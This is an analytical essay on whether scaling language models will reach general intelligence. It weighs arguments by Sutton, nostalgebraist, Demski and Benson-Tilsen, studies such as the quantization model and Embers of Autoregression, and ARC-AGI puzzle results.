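Many supporters of language models cite Sutton's essay, but he does not share their enthusiasm. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that Sutton didn't consider language models an application of his lesson. Sutton called this "an interesting question" and said that the models clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to perform better and scale further. If he is right, language models will be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and lost to one that scaled better.

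He objects that imitating people who understand the world is different from understanding it. In his view, a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen, and it doesn't change when something unexpected happens. It also has no goal beyond predicting text, so nothing in its ordinary use defines a right answer for it to learn from.

Patel replied that imitation gives a model a starting point, since a model that already gets some answers right can then learn from experience. He added that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton considers mathematics a special case, because the consequences of assumptions can be computed, while a system has to act in the world to learn the consequences of its actions. He granted that researchers could begin with human knowledge and add a scalable method later, but said this had always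 turned out badly in practice. He guessed that people become too attached to the approach they started with.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which builds on a model pretrained on human text, is so far a counterexample to that last claim. But it works best where a program can check the answer, which is close to the exception Sutton allows. If he is right about the rest, learning continually from ordinary experience is the one large problem that scaling has left unsolved. He doesn't think this requires an unknown principle, since reinforcement learning is already about learning from experience, but someone would still have to make it work in a general system.

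### Falling loss and growing intelligence

Branwen's argument also depends on how much ability each reduction in loss brings. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist, or nost (2021), agrees with the enthusiasts that more compute and data will keep lowering the loss, perhaps all the way to the floor set by the unpredictability of text. He also accepts that a model that had learned every pattern in its text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. He doubts only that models get smarter fast enough along the way. Scaling matters a great deal if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute, but if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times as much, the theory could be correct and have no practical importance.

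The enthusiasts' evidence was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, but nost thought nobody had measured this properly. With worked examples in its input, GPT-3 did about as well on most of the tasks he considered as BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either the prompts failed to bring out most of GPT-3's ability or the extra parameters had added very little. He suspected that prompts were a poor test. An experimenter can get a mouse to show what it can do by putting food at the end of a maze, but GPT-3 was trained to continue text, including text by people who make mistakes, so its answers may not show the best it can do.

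Experiments by another blogger, janus, supported his suspicion. When GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it had often just repeated the French or produced a blank line instead of attempting a translation. The examples seemed mainly to show GPT-3 that it should translate, rather than teach it how. In the comments on nost's post, janus reported a similar result for sorting five numbers. GPT-3 succeeded 28% of the time with a description of the task and 50% with ten examples, but 76% with no examples when the prompt looked like documentation for the programming language Python.

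These results weaken one of Branwen's premises, because learning from examples may have been less of a new ability than it seemed. But they don't show that scaling added little. If GPT-3 could do more than its prompts brought out, the comparison with BERT underestimated its abilities. Later, nost added that a method for training the prompt had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, although he knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

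nost himself thought that scaling mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. OpenAI had reported that small models answered "George Washington" whether someone asked for the first or the second president, and that only models with about 3 billion parameters understood the order. nost gave several models a list of presidents and looked at the probabilities they assigned to each next name. Even when the name a small model ranked first was wrong, the right name was often among its top ten. The models had improved gradually, but the earlier test was too coarse to show this, so the improvement looked like a new stage of understanding.

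janus replied that gradual improvement can still have abrupt consequences. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the result. The chance of finishing is then

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. These models would have a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 7, 69 and 693 steps, respectively. nost had not considered this effect before. He pointed out that ordinary writing also takes many steps yet improves smoothly, partly because an odd word rarely ruins everything after it. But he thought the effect might explain GPT-3's sudden jump in arithmetic, the only such jump he knew of when he wrote the post.

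The reply makes "smarter in kind" hard to define. A model that is only more reliable at every step can complete work its predecessor would almost never finish, even though none of the steps is new.

### The forecasts and what followed

In a July 2021 post, nost predicted that larger language models would automate routine work with language but would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. Their text would sound more like abstract reasoning, but they would remain weaker at it than at other things, and little would come of it. By November he no longer stood by every claim in the post. He had learned of early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Its organisers had presented two tasks on which performance rose smoothly with model size and two on which it jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

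The prediction about abstract reasoning was wrong, and reasoning has since been one of the areas of fastest progress. GPT-3 had attracted attention for three-digit arithmetic. DeepSeek's pretrained model could already solve some problems from a mathematics competition, and reinforcement learning enabled it to solve most of them. But the prediction was about what would happen as models got larger, and most of DeepSeek's gain came from reinforcement learning. Companies have changed their data and methods along with the size of their models, so the record doesn't show what size alone would have done.

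nost also predicted that larger models would go longer without a mistake but that the mistakes would be just as senseless. He gave the example of a GPT-3 plot summary in which Dumbledore, the headmaster in the Harry Potter books, dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing. Demski's experience in 2025 was partly similar. When he asked successive models to prove new theorems, the basic logical errors did not disappear but became harder to spot. That is one person's impression of models that have since been replaced, and an error that a mathematician has to search for is already different from a resurrected headmaster.

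In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Branwen wrote that the scaling curves had still not bent and made forecasts for the next two years, which he annotated in 2025. He had expected continual learning to arise naturally when companies kept training a model on new data. In 2025 he thought research strongly supported this, but nobody was using it in practice. He had also expected the largest image models to stop being fooled by deliberately altered pictures. That forecast remained unproven because researchers had stopped studying the question.

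Another of his notes shows that scale had not made the choice of network design irrelevant by 2025. In 2020 he had suggested that older designs would probably have worked too, given more compute, and that very simple networks might not even need attention. Five years later, networks without attention were surprisingly competitive in research but still distinctly inferior, and companies did not use them.

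Branwen expected discoveries to continue. He predicted that the two years would bring at least one development nobody saw coming, and he cited diffusion models as a precedent. This image-generation method had come "out of nowhere" in 2020 and taken over the field. He also expected further gains from having models reason step by step and then training them on their own best answers, and in 2025 he noted that these gains had not run out. There is still plenty to discover in a field that regularly produces such surprises, although none of these developments was a theory of intelligence.

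### Why progress might stop near human level

Demski began his side of the dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen by extrapolating a trend in ability instead of loss. He rated the writing of GPT-1 in 2018 at roughly elementary-school level, GPT-2 at middle-school level and GPT-3 at high-school level. He compared GPT-4 to an undergraduate in every subject at once, and Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, to a graduate student. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4's mistakes in elementary arithmetic. But the models had improved steadily, and he thought it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped right around human level.

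Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because the training data comes from people. A system that learns by imitating human writing could easily stall within the human range. Demski agreed that this invalidated his argument, at least as he had written it.

The concession matters more for superintelligence, their main subject, than for human-level AI, because a system limited by human performance could still match people. The limit could be lower if writing leaves out much of how people think, and Benson-Tilsen believes it does. He says mathematicians publish their finished proofs but hardly ever the small failed ideas and false starts that led to them.

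Demski then argued that later training methods had raised the limit. Pretraining alone can at best reach the level at which people can produce a lot of data. Training on human preferences raises the limit to the best quality people can recognise, which may be better than anything they could write themselves. With verifiable rewards, the limit depends on what a program can test, and tests can measure performance far above the human level. These two changes had persuaded him that laboratories can replace a method when its returns fall.

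Demski's argument differs from Branwen's because he assumes that new ideas will be necessary and relies on the companies to find them in time. His rate of about one major change every two years comes from a single interval, the 22 months between ChatGPT and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. If the rate is right and the changes arrive independently, the Erlang formula from the previous section gives a 71% chance of at least two more within five years, but only an 11% chance of at least five. The argument therefore works only if very few changes are missing and they are about as hard to find as the last two.

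The two men also compared AI progress to water rising behind a dam. Demski saw that the water was already high and rising fast. Benson-Tilsen replied that nobody should extrapolate the rise, because another dam upstream, the store of human text, had recently opened and could not open any further. Demski thought most of that water had yet to arrive, and that it might burst a second dam. He argued that even a model with no originality could search the whole research literature and combine its ideas into working programs. He considers the failure to combine separate papers into one system a major bottleneck in the past 50 years of AI research.

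Demski expected little from larger training runs alone, so most of his final estimate of about 30% depends on changes in method that nobody had yet made. His two earlier figures, 50% and 60%, had different deadlines. Benson-Tilsen introduced the 50% as a forecast for 2029 and later argued against the 60% as a forecast for 2030. Demski also admitted that his views on timing depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. His median was decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after talking with Daniel Kokotajlo.

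## The argument that the abilities were already in the data

Branwen and Demski both take a model's success at a task as a sign that it has part of what general intelligence requires. But the task may instead have needed less intelligence than people had thought. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen complains of a missing update. When people see a language model do something impressive, they revise their opinion of the model but forget to revise their opinion of the task. If web text already held good examples of most things that people later asked the models to do, the models could have succeeded by absorbing those examples. Their success would then show little about how many ideas are missing.

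### The missing update

People did lower their estimate of what chess requires. Many had assumed that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play at the highest level. But when a program beat Garry Kasparov, few concluded that it was generally intelligent, because it had won by massive search and couldn't do anything else.

Benson-Tilsen objects to putting everything a computer can do into a single category called "capabilities" and drawing conclusions from the category's growth without asking what is in it. He calls this "mushing" and illustrates it with the search engine. Someone who pretended not to know that people wrote the text on the screen, or that search is a narrow task, could call the search engine a huge advance in machine poetry, because computers once couldn't write a poem and now a few keystrokes produce one as good as those of the American poet Billy Collins.

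Unlike a search engine, a language model writes sentences that nobody has written before, so Benson-Tilsen's claim is about concepts. He thinks a model's concepts are mostly "in the data", a phrase he admits is vague. The model can, within limits, combine them in new ways and draw new conclusions from them, but it doesn't rework them to fit a new context as a person would. Further training gives it more concepts, though these too are mostly in the data.

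Thane Ruthenis, who doubts that language models will scale to AGI, reacted to their success in a similar way. He was surprised at how far interpolation, or filling in answers that lie between the examples a system has seen, could go. He thinks the models learn compact procedures rather than simply looking answers up, but that the variety of their examples limits what those procedures can do. He mainly revised his view of human concepts, which turned out to have a great deal of structure that brute force could exploit.

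Benson-Tilsen also explains why people misread language models' success at language. When a person says the right things about category theory, listeners can infer that the person has a feel for the underlying objects, would recognise them in an unfamiliar setting and could work out what changes if one property is dropped. He calls this a "broken inference" when it is applied to language models. Developers train them on short tasks that are easy to score and have plenty of examples, while much of the behaviour that reveals understanding takes a long time, has no clear score and leaves few examples to train on. He finds image generators about as impressive as language models, but he thinks fluent text persuades people more because computers had been making intricate pictures for years, while only people had written intricate prose.

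Demski accepts part of this. In 2016 he privately gave deep learning a 50% chance of being the right approach to AGI. If it was, he expected the first AGI to work through language and to have much more crystallised intelligence (stored knowledge and practised skills) than fluid intelligence (the ability to work out unfamiliar problems). When something like this happened, he was so surprised that he decided his real probability must have been well below 50%. He had also assumed that a computer able to converse as fluently as current models would understand more than they do.

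He sees two possible explanations for the disappointment, and they are one reason his forecasts divide into a short scenario and a long one. Fluency may need less understanding than he had thought, which is the missing update. Or the two may go together after all, and today's models may be like the first aeroplanes, early versions of a technology whose other features take longer to arrive.

### Revising both opinions

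Some invented numbers make the argument easier to judge. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a system has the core ideas of intelligence and a 0.8 chance that a certain task requires them, and that the two are independent. The system does the task if it has the ideas or if the task doesn't require them. It fails only when it lacks the ideas and the task requires them, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the chance of success is 0.36. By Bayes' rule,

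$$P(\text{has ideas}\mid\text{success}) = \frac{0.2}{0.36} \approx 0.56$$

$$P(\text{task requires them}\mid\text{success}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.36} \approx 0.44$$

A single success nearly triples the chance that the system has the ideas and nearly halves the chance that the task requires them. Someone who still believes that the task very probably requires them has failed to update the second probability.

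If the system then succeeds at another task, the result depends on how the two tasks are related. They may be independent, each with its own 0.2 chance of being easy, or a single cause, such as good coverage in the training data, may have made both easy.

| Evidence | Chance that the system has the ideas | Chance that the original task requires them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| One success | 0.56 | 0.44 |
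| Two successes, independent tasks | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Two successes, one shared cause | 0.56 | 0.44 |

If the tasks are independent, the other success also restores much of the missing update. Two separate lucky breaks are unlikely, so the original task probably did require the ideas after all, and the system probably had them. If both successes have the same cause, the other success adds no evidence, because anyone who knew that the data made one task easy could have predicted it.

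The two sides disagree about this correlation. People who infer from a long list of achievements that little remains to be discovered treat the items as at least partly separate evidence. Benson-Tilsen treats them more like repeated readings from one instrument. Even a modest suspicion of a shared cause limits how much a long list can prove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one cause decides whether all the tasks are easy, and that the tasks are independent if there is no such cause. The chance that the system has the ideas then never rises above 93%, however many tasks it does. If the chance of a shared cause is 50%, the limit is 71%.

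The result also depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who gives the system only a 0.05 chance of having the ideas should, after one success, raise that chance to 0.21 and lower the chance that the task requires them from 0.8 to 0.17. The chess program's builders knew that it had no such ideas, so the starting chance was close to 0 and almost the whole revision was to the chance that the task required them.

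The same arithmetic explains why inferring understanding from convincing talk fails for a model. A person who doesn't understand category theory might have a 1% chance of talking about it convincingly, so convincing talk from a person would raise the probability that they understand it from 0.2 to 0.96. A model that has absorbed the textbooks may have a 20% chance or more of talking convincingly without understanding, so the same talk would raise the probability only to 0.56 or less.

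However, this calculation gives too much weight to failure, since a single failure would prove that the system lacks the ideas. People who understand a subject also make mistakes. Suppose instead that a system with the ideas succeeds at an unfamiliar variation of a task 70% of the time and a system without them 20% of the time. A failure then lowers the probability that the system has the ideas from 0.56 to 0.32. The example also assumes that a system either has the ideas or lacks them, but Demski thinks that current models have a little fluid intelligence. He understands Benson-Tilsen to be saying that they have none.

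### Skills learned in order of frequency

The argument needs an explanation of how training data could make so many different tasks easy at once. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a mechanism that would do this, although the paper was written to explain scaling laws. It supposes that predicting text depends on a very large number of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a network has either learned a given quantum or not. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful first.

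They also assume that usefulness follows a power law. If the skills are numbered from the most to the least frequently used, a randomly chosen prediction depends on skill *k* with probability

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where ζ, the Riemann zeta function, only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let *b* be the average loss on a prediction when the network lacks the skill it needs, and *a* the average loss when it has the skill. After the network has learned *n* skills, its loss above the floor comes entirely from the skills it still lacks:

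$$L_n - L_\infty = (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The excess loss therefore falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. If α is 0.1, learning ten times as many skills cuts the excess loss by 21%, since $10^{-0.1}$ is about 0.79. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger learns ten times as many skills. If each skill instead requires a fixed number of examples, ten times the data teaches only about eight times as many, because each new skill is rarer than the last, and the excess loss falls by 19%. In both cases, the loss falls smoothly even though the network learns each skill suddenly.

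The model also gives an idea of how much a network could learn from coverage alone. Suppose that α is 0.1 and that learning a skill takes 1,000 examples, a figure chosen only for illustration. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with Chinchilla, would then teach about 24 million skills, the rarest of which would be useful only once in 1.4 billion tokens. Such a network would seem able to do almost anything that people commonly write about, yet about 17% of its predictions would still depend on a skill it had not learned. Someone who tested it mainly on familiar tasks would see it succeed repeatedly, each time because its training data had contained enough examples of the skills needed.

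However, the model doesn't show that the skills are shallow. Michaud and colleagues allow a quantum to be an algorithm as well as a fact, and they cite Branwen's point that memorising sums becomes very inefficient as the numbers get larger. A general method of reasoning would help with an enormous number of predictions, so a network would learn it early if frequency alone decided the order of learning. Benson-Tilsen's conclusion therefore also assumes that the core ideas are hard for a network to represent or that text contains too little evidence of them. Demski says his own side's argument likewise requires the ideas to be available to the network and the data to select for them.

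The evidence for the mechanism is good in an artificial setting but weak in language. Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. The task in each puzzle is to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 is odd or even. Small networks learned the puzzles roughly from most to least common. As the data grew, they mastered each puzzle rather suddenly, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law.

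For language, they used Pythia, a family of openly available models. The loss of the six smaller models fell with size along a power law with exponent 0.083. They left out the largest model, which did not fit the curve. To look for the skills themselves, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped together those for which training would have adjusted the model's parameters in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which each token continued a numerical sequence. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should fall with their rank along a line of slope −1.08 on a logarithmic plot. The measured slope was −1.24, and they estimated the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

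This agreement is even less informative than it looks. The theory concerns the loss above a floor, but the exponent of 0.083 describes the whole average loss. The Chinchilla law does separate out the floor, and its fall of a third in excess loss for ten times the compute implies an exponent of about 0.35. The expected slope would then be about −1.35, which is slightly closer to the measurement than −1.08. Since exponents of 0.08 and 0.35 fit the measurement about equally well, the agreement can't confirm much. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. For most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They explain this by saying that most predictions use many skills, but they concede that a simple smooth process might be a better explanation.

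Later work has extended the idea and proposed alternatives. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) applies it to board games and reports that the frequency of positions in Connect Four and Pentago also follows a power law, so the pattern isn't limited to human writing. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete skills but proposes a "Domino" model, in which the number of training steps grows in proportion to the number of skills learned. In the quantization model, rarer skills take longer to learn, so loss falls more slowly with training steps than with parameters. In the Domino model, the two exponents are equal, which the paper describes as closer to published results, though it doesn't claim that the model fully describes scaling. At an exponent of 0.083 for parameters, the quantization model gives 0.077 for steps, so the two models would be hard to tell apart using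 language data. The argument about missing ideas doesn't depend on which model is correct, because a network would still be most likely to have the common skills.

### Accuracy that follows frequency

A more direct test compares tasks that are equally complicated but differ in how often they occur in text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do better on the more common tasks and when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even if the task had a fixed procedure that didn't depend on likelihood. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

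A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13, which people on internet forums often use to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, is about 60 times as common in web text as a shift of 2, though anyone who knows the method can apply either. GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, if they don't come, so be it", but with a shift of 2 it decoded the same sentence as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

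McCoy and colleagues varied the likelihood of the answer by taking 100 sentences from a news service, replacing some of the words with improbable ones of the same length, and then shuffling the words. GPT-4's accuracy at decoding a cipher was 51% when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a shuffled one. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% and 53%. The likelihood of the input had a smaller effect, as they had predicted. GPT-4 correctly put 21% of likely sentences into a cipher and 11% of unlikely ones. They also ruled out the explanation that the models fail because they work with tokens and don't know how words are spelled, since GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words.

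Their explanation again uses Bayes' rule. The best answer for a given input is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

where the left-hand factor measures how well an answer fits the coded text and the other how likely the answer would be without it. In a cipher only one answer fits, so its likelihood as ordinary English should be irrelevant. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give some credit to other answers. Suppose that an odd but correct sentence fits the code 20 times as well as a fluent alternative, and that the fluent sentence is 100 times as likely in ordinary text. The fluent sentence then wins by five to one. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the models carry out this calculation, only that something trained to predict text would tend to behave as if it did.

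These results support the idea of a shared cause, because a list of GPT-4's successes would partly be a list of common tasks. They also illustrate the broken inference, since a person who decoded a message with a shift of 13 could presumably decode one with a shift of 2. But the results don't show that GPT-4 had only stored examples. It decoded 13% of the shuffled sentences, which it can't have seen in training, so it must have had at least a rough general procedure. People also read common words faster than rare ones, though they can read both. McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts and claimed only that some tasks are harder for the models than others, not that the models can't do them.

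The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the difference in performance between common and rare tasks had disappeared. Earlier models were much better at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9% respectively. The difference returned when the tasks became harder. If every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With less likely sentences, it was also better at ciphers that shift letters by 13 places than at those that shift them by 12.

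The likelihood of the answer still mattered a good deal. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy rose from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was unlikely. For ciphers and acronyms, it wrote far more for the rare version of the task than for the common one, although its accuracy on the two was nearly the same.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning therefore seems to have weakened the shared cause without removing it. An o1 that can form acronyms from second letters as reliably as from first letters is using something close to the general procedure, so this should count as a fresh success in the probability example. However, OpenAI hasn't published the details of o1's training, so outsiders can't rule out that it included practice on similar puzzles. Both experiments are good evidence that frequency shaped what the tested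 models could do. But companies have since replaced those models several times, so the results are a poor guide to how large the effect is in 2026.

### Documents that teach procedures

"In the data" can mean that a document contains the answer to a question, which a model can learn and return much as a search engine would. It can also mean that a document contains an example of the method, which a model has to learn and apply to a new case, much as a student would.

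In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues tried to find out which of these a language model relies on. For two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they estimated how strongly the documents in a 2.5-billion-token sample of the pretraining data influenced particular answers. For factual questions, the models relied on a mostly different set of documents for each question. For three simple kinds of mathematical problem, a document that influenced the answer to one question often had a similar influence on the answers to other questions of the same kind. The most influential documents for these problems often showed how to reach a solution, either with a formula or in computer code. They conclude that the models' approach is unlike retrieval and more like a general strategy assembled from many documents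 containing similar reasoning.

This counts against the idea that the models work like a search engine when they do mathematics. It's compatible with Benson-Tilsen's more careful claim, since the methods were in the documents and the models didn't invent them. The problems were simple, and text contains many demonstrations of how to solve problems like them. Ruis and colleagues could say only that a model had learned a method from its documents, not how far beyond those documents it could go. Still, learning a method and applying it to new numbers is more than people usually mean when they say an ability was already in the data.

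More recent experiments have trained models on procedures without the human writing that usually surrounds them. Procedural data is text generated by an explicit algorithm, such as sequences from a formal language or the output of a simple program. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes networks trained first on such data. Specific types of procedural data significantly improved particular abilities in algorithmic reasoning, and the paper also examines where in the network the useful structure lies. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) applies the idea to larger models, which get a short warm-up on abstract data before ordinary training on language, code or mathematics. The warm-up improved later training in several domains and at several model sizes, and it taught the models things that complemented what they learned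 from the standard data.

Both sides can use these results. Some of what looks like reasoning ability can come from data with no facts in it, so a network can acquire more from its examples than a store of human knowledge. But a human programmer still chose each algorithm, and different types of data helped with different abilities. That difference is what one would expect if a model's competence consisted of many separately learned skills, since a single general ability to learn procedures would presumably depend less on the type of data.

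Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises the same question, because it trains a model on its own attempts instead of on reasoning that people have written. If it mainly brings out skills the model already has, then the later gains in reasoning also come from the pretraining data and share a cause with the earlier successes. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) assumes this in its mathematical model, where fine-tuning changes how often existing skills are used but not the skills themselves. The paper takes this assumption from earlier experiments, so it doesn't add evidence that reinforcement learning works this way.

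Even if the assumption is correct, the data may contain each skill but no document that combines them in a useful sequence. In the paper's model, no single skill has to solve the whole problem. The system chooses one skill at each step, and the trainer checks only the final answer. With 10 skills and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and perhaps very few of them lead to a solution. Knowing where the skills came from doesn't settle whether finding such a sequence takes a new idea or only a great many attempts, because that depends on how the system searches.

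### Whether the argument can explain away any success

Demski's objection, that people can always describe the latest success as something easier than real creativity, applies especially to explanations based on training data. The pretraining text is so large that it nearly always contains something that resembles the task. If a model proves a theorem, people can say the methods were in the literature, and if it writes a good short story, they can say the training data included thousands of stories. If people give this explanation after every success and never beforehand, it doesn't support the bottleneck view.

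People can also use the same phrase to excuse any failure. Benson-Tilsen reports that when he points out something language models can't do, people who consider them nearly AGI sometimes reply that it wasn't in the data. He takes this as partial agreement with him, which is fair, because someone who explains failures by a lack of data has accepted that data accounts for much of the success. But nobody can settle anything with the phrase until someone says, before a given task is tested, whether it is in the data.

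McCoy and colleagues showed that this is possible by estimating how common each task was, predicting which version would be harder, and then testing the models. Their predictions could have been wrong, and the one about common and rare versions largely failed for o1's easier tasks. Michaud and colleagues suggest going further and forecasting new abilities from how often a skill would help to predict the training text. Nobody outside the companies can easily do this for a leading model, because its training data is mostly secret. Frequency has also become harder to define, since a company can create millions of practice attempts at a task that rarely appears on the web.

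Benson-Tilsen resists part of this demand. When the researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked him to specify what future systems would be unable to do, he named some tests, but he also defended judgements that can't be turned into bets. People decide whether a defendant acted intentionally, or whether an idea is worth pursuing, without a precise definition. He thinks he should likewise be able to say that the models plainly don't understand things, without having to find a small example that doesn't turn out to be surprisingly well represented in the data. This is a reasonable description of how people judge one another, but his own broken inference shows that those judgements go wrong when people apply them to machines. An impression that a model doesn't understand is not obviously more reliable than an impression that it does.

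Anyone who sees a model succeed at a task should lower their estimate of what the task required, and the probability example shows that leaving out this update is a mistake. But the update is weak as an independent argument because its size depends on evidence about the task. It should be large where experimenters have found that accuracy closely follows how often examples appear in the training data, and small where a model does equally well on common and rare versions of a difficult task.

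### The cost of a wider range of tasks

The other objection is that the explanation becomes less plausible as the models succeed at more kinds of task. The web is full of translations, so it is easy to believe that web text made translation easy. It is harder to believe that the same text also made competition mathematics, programming, legal drafting and medical questions easy, with no core ideas behind any of them. Each additional kind of task requires another coincidence, unless the data really does cover them all.

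The probability example can be extended to more kinds of success. After one success, the chance that the system has the core ideas was 0.56. Suppose that if coverage explains all the successes so far, it has a 90% chance of also explaining success at the next kind of task. Ten more kinds of success then raise the chance that the system has the core ideas to 0.78, and twenty raise it to 0.91. If coverage instead has a 99% chance of explaining each new success, the figures are only 0.58 and 0.60. The disagreement about the missing update therefore depends largely on how surprising it is that the data covers one more subject.

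The range of the models' abilities isn't very surprising for most office work, because people have written about nearly every profession and AI companies add training material where they want better performance. Benson-Tilsen's point about short, easily scored tasks also implies that the range is narrower than it looks. Mathematics problems and programming exercises cover different subjects, but a program can grade the answers to both. He expects the boundary of what models can do to move gradually from short tasks towards long ones, and more computing power to move it only a little at any given time. Success on long projects with unclear goals should therefore count for more than success in another subject with the same format. So should success on puzzles such as ARC-AGI, whose designers try to make each puzzle unfamiliar.

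Nick Tarleton's comment on the 2023 post seems about right on the size of the effect. He agreed that the missing update should weaken the inference from past to future success, but he didn't think it made the inference invalid. So far, learning systems have produced a great deal of ability from relatively few ideas, and this took less new understanding than he would have guessed. Tarleton also noticed that the broken inference fails in both directions, since models often don't behave like a person who understands a subject, but they don't behave like a person who fails to understand it either.

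The wider the range of tasks models can do, the more the data must contain for this argument to hold. Stored answers can explain success at trivia. To do arithmetic with new numbers, models must have learned methods from the data, and to write long programs or unfamiliar proofs, they must have learned how to choose and combine methods. If the range widens far enough, the argument becomes the claim that human writing contains the procedures for intelligent thought and that a large network can extract them. That claim would no longer support the bottleneck view, because training would have supplied the missing ideas without anyone having to discover them.

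Benson-Tilsen recognises this and says that he and Demski would have found a real point of disagreement if Demski believed the core algorithms were in the training data. Demski does believe something close to that. He expects models to need new abstractions to keep improving at proofs, and thinks they will learn to invent them while reasoning. His version of the missing update is that progress needs fewer deep insights than he used to think and comes more from small improvements. Benson-Tilsen replies that writing leaves out most of the process of discovery, so a model that learned every method in the literature could still lack the ability that produced them. If he is right, models should apply and combine known concepts well but form their own badly, however wide the range of subjects becomes.

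## Tests with unfamiliar tasks and small amounts of data

If a language model's abilities come from examples in its training data, they should weaken on tasks that the data doesn't cover. Experimenters can check this by inventing tasks that nobody has written about, or by training a model on so little text that most things are missing from it. Both approaches measure how much a system has to see before it can do something new. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this measure and published a set of puzzles to go with it.

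### Chollet's definition and an ARC puzzle

Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By this definition, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying enough practice or by building in the solution, as the makers of chess programs did. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet later co-founded, similarly defines AGI in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

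In each of the 2019 puzzles, a few pairs of coloured grids follow an unstated rule, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives typical rules, such as moving objects as if gravity pulled them, or removing everything except the largest structure. The invented puzzle below combines these two rules. Each digit stands for a colour and each dot for an empty cell.

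```
Example 1           Example 2           Test

22..  ->  ....      ...4  ->  ....      .77.  ->  ?
2..3      22..      ..44      ....      ..7.
....      2...      5...      ...4      ....
                    ....      ..44      6...

....
```

In the first example, the 3 disappears and the shape made of 2s moves down one row. A solver might guess the rule is to keep that colour, or to move the shape down one row. The second example rules out both guesses, because the surviving shape has a different colour and falls two rows. Keeping the largest object and dropping it to the floor fits both examples. So in the test grid, the 6 disappears and the 7s fall three rows.

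Someone solving this only needs to know that shapes are objects and that objects can fall. The real puzzles also rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a model can't succeed by remembering the answers to others. ARC Prize has since released two harder versions. The table gives an early and a late score for each. The models o3, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are all from OpenAI.

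| Version | Early score | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20%, competition winner, 2020 | 53.5%, competition entry, 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3.0%, o3, May 2025 | 92.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.50%, Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 62.7% on the standard test software and 99.9% on software with OpenAI's own memory features, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

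### The rise on the grid puzzles

The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The 2024 entry used test-time training, in which a network adjusts its parameters on a puzzle's own examples before answering. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that such systems can outperform pretrained models, even though they do all their task-specific learning after they are given the puzzle.

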